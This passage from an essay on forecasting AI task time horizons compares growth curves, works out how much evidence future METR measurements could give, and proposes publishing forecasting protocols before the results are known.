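Two of these three curves accelerate, so equal weights give acceleration two thirds of the total. Splitting the weight equally between steady and accelerating growth instead moves the average to May 2031. Moss also considers putting all the weight on acceleration, split evenly between the quadratic and the power law, which gives March 2030.

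We need the shape of each distribution to calculate more than the mixture's average. A shifted log-normal, which is slightly skewed, can match each of Moss's averages and 95% intervals. With these curves, the equal-weight mixture has a median in early October 2030 and a 95% range from October 2028 to July 2033. About 60% of its variance comes from the differences between the three average dates.

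Suppose the forecaster gives 10% weight to Moss's curve with a ceiling, on which the horizon almost never reaches 125 years, and 30% to each of the others. The median moves by only about four months, to February 2031. The mean no longer exists, because 10% of the probability has no date. A simulation may obscure this if it records its last year in place of "never". The reported mean is then in late 2037 if the simulation ends in 2100, and in late 2047 if it ends in 2200.

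The median is less sensitive to the ceiling's weight, but a weight of 20% still moves it to August 2031, and above 50% there is no median date either.

### Reporting the mixture

The median alone would hide the disagreement between the curves. A table of the chance that the horizon has passed 125 years by a given date keeps it visible:

| Curve | Weight | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2032 |
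|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 79% |
| Power law | 30% | 38% | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| Quadratic | 30% | 58% | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| Ceiling | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture | | 29% | 49% | 62% | 83% |

The mixture gives about even odds that the horizon will have passed 125 years by the end of 2030, because it combines two curves on which this is probable with two on which it almost certainly will not happen. Readers can also put in their own weights.

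A short summary can give the chance of "never" and the quartiles. For this mixture, there is a 10% chance of "never" and a 25% chance of a date before November 2029, rising to 50% before February 2031 and 75% before August 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives separate forecasts of whether and when most of a panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The 2050 figure, which is often quoted alone, leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree by 2100. Including that chance moves the date with even odds to about 2057.

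### How much evidence a test can give

Before waiting for new data, a forecaster can calculate how well they are likely to separate two curves. Suppose both forecasts are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their centres are d standard deviations apart. Measure the result y in standard deviations from forecast A, so that forecast B is centred at d. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of B is then

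ln LR = d · y − d²/2

If B is right, y equals d on average, so the expected evidence for B is d² − d²/2 = d²/2. If A is right, the expected evidence for A is also d²/2.

| Distance d | Typical odds for the right forecast | Chance that the result favours the wrong one | Chance of odds of at least 20 to 1 for the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 31% | under 1% |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 16% | 31% |
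| 2.45 | 20 to 1 | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 90 to 1 | 7% | 69% |

Evidence from independent results adds up, so six results at a distance of 1 provide as much evidence as one at 2.45. Results from six AI models tested on the same tasks provide less evidence because they share errors.

The standard deviation has to include both the error of the forecast and the error of the measurement:

total error = √(forecast error² + measurement error²)

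Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest horizons on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, we can compare three continuations. Doublings could keep taking 3.6 months, each could take 10% less time than the one before, or growth could slow immediately to METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months.

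The next table assumes a measurement error of half a doubling. The random-walk formula used for older technologies, with the same rough values for AI, gives a forecast error of 0.86 doublings after one year and 1.31 after two.

| | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing: horizon | 131 hours | 431 hours |
| Steady: horizon | 403 hours | 4,060 hours |
| Accelerating: horizon | 576 hours | 55,000 hours |
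| Typical odds, steady against slowing | 3.7 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Typical odds, steady against accelerating | 1.1 to 1 | 37 to 1 |

A forecaster who counted only the measurement error would expect odds of about 190 to 1 between steady and slowing growth in 2027, instead of 3.7 to 1. If the measurement were as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, the odds would fall to 2.2 to 1.

### Choosing what to measure, and when

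A test in September 2027 could give some evidence of a slowdown but almost none about further acceleration. Waiting another year would help in principle, but a task of 4,060 hours takes a person about two years. Timing one person on it would cost about $200,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. The measurement error by then would probably be much larger than half a doubling, so the 37 to 1 figure is optimistic.

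Cotra argues that time horizons may also stop being a clear measure for tasks of several weeks, because people can divide most such projects into smaller pieces. A colleague of hers at METR proposed using the time a large team would need. A forecaster who expects this problem should choose a different quantity now or set a test date before it arises.

The best quantity to test next is one on which the rival forecasts differ by a lot relative to the error. Naam's dispute with forecasters who expect a fast takeoff, for example, is about real research rather than benchmarks, so another point on METR's chart would do little to settle it. Repeating OpenAI's internal measurements would be more useful. The published success rates imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes in October 2026. If the horizon doubles every 150 days, it will reach about 86 minutes a year later, but if it continues at the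 slower pace seen from March to October, it will reach only about 23. With a total error of one doubling, the result would typically favor one forecast over the other by about 6 to 1, provided OpenAI uses comparable tasks both times.

Figures on how much researchers use AI agents would be much less useful. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Heavy use is likely whether agents greatly speed up research or are merely convenient, so another rise would hardly change the odds between these explanations.

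### Severe tests and escape routes

Karl Popper argued that a theory gains support only from predictions that put it at risk. Deborah Mayo made this requirement more precise with the idea of a severe test. In her account, a result supports a claim to the extent that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false.

Suppose someone who expects steady 3.6-month doublings predicts a horizon above 60 hours in September 2027. A correct prediction would be only weak evidence for steady growth, because the horizon has an 87% chance of exceeding 60 hours even if growth slows to seven-month doublings. The chance of exceeding 230 hours is 79% under steady growth and 21% under slowing growth, so passing that threshold would be moderately good evidence against the slowdown.

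Forecasters can avoid such tests by adjusting a model's free parameters. For example, they can keep postponing the date when a hyperbola reaches infinity, or keep raising the ceiling in a saturation model. The general idea then remains untested, even if each version of it fails.

Leaving the choice of measure open has the same effect. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the accelerating line in the *AI 2027* scenario reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. That line was far too high, since the Forecasting Research Institute gives the record as 1.5 hours in late April 2026. Yet in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The scenario was thus too fast on one measure and too slow on another, so its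 supporters and critics can each claim success unless they choose the measure beforehand.

Some revisions are still legitimate. Imre Lakatos argued that scientists are right to protect a promising theory with new assumptions if these lead to new predictions and some of them come true. In the 1840s, the planet Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, Vulcan. That revision was also legitimate when he made it, but nobody ever found the planet.

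By this standard, a forecaster may add a break or change a parameter after a miss, but should not count the data that prompted the change as support for the new version. The revised dates that Lifland and colleagues gave for a superhuman AI researcher, mostly in 2027, could prove wrong, but that milestone depends on a company's preferences, which outsiders cannot easily observe. Forecasts of the next measured speed-up would provide a clearer test.

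Using new tasks can also be a legitimate revision, and METR needed harder ones. But a forecast about the old tasks applies to the new ones only if some AI models have scores on both.

### Three public forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Doubling a little less than twice a year implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she allowed for faster recent growth. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

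Faisal's figure of about a work week is near the upper end of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is provisional because the year was not over and METR had changed the tasks, but it suggests that the March revision may have been too large. Lee reports that David Rein of METR had called the measurement "extremely noisy" and warned against reading too much into the Opus 4.6 result.

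The three trends in *METR Time Horizons* predict different time horizons for a model released in early September. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon would be about 13 hours with doublings every seven months, 34 hours with doublings every three and a half months, and 24 hours with a gradual return from the fast rate to the slow one. With a total error of 0.9 doublings, a measured horizon of 40 hours would favour the fast trend over the seven-month trend by about 4.5 to 1, but over the gradual return by only 1.3 to 1.

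The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts expected it to double roughly every seven months. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

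The experts' longer forecast, which gave even odds that an AI model would reach eight hours by 2030, looks even more cautious. Their two medians imply that the horizon would double only about every three years after 2026. Superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling about every 20 months. If the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's 50% and 80% horizons is similar to Claude Mythos Preview's (about 16 hours to 3.1), Astra's 80% horizon would already be just under eight hours. This is a rough estimate that combines two collections of tasks, and the ratio may have changed.

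The survey also shows why the timing of a test matters. It stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who responded in the last few days could have seen the Mythos result before answering.

### What to publish before the next test

A short protocol, published with a date before the results are known, makes it much harder to change the test afterwards. It should cover six points:

1. **Data.** Fix the same choices as before fitting a trend, such as the version of the tasks. Say what happens if METR changes the tasks, for example that the forecast will use the old version or a conversion based on at least five models tested on both.
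2. **Curves.** Give each formula with its parameters or their prior distributions. A curve that someone adds later can compete from then on but gets no credit for earlier results.
3. **Prior weights.** State the weight of each curve, with reasons, and reserve some for possibilities not on the list.
4. **Scoring rule.** Choose a proper score and say how it will allow for measurement error. The forecasts should include at least quartiles. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert gives a 25% chance that company value per employee in 2026 will be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it will be $21 million or more.
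5. **Dates.** Set a closing date for forecasts, a last release date for the AI models and a deadline for measuring them. Say what happens if a measurement is missing. After its update of 8 May 2026, for example, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon.
6. **Consequences.** Calculate beforehand which results would lower each curve's weight.

For the three continuations from 40 hours, with equal prior weights and a total error of one doubling, the last point could look like this:

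| Horizon in September 2027 | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 400 hours | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| 1,000 hours | 1% | 36% | 62% |

Such a table can also show that the list of curves is incomplete. If the horizon were only 50 hours in September 2027, it would have risen by just a quarter in a year. The slowing curve would still get 97% of the weight, even though it predicted that the horizon would more than triple. A forecaster who thinks this result is possible should add a curve with a ceiling before the test.
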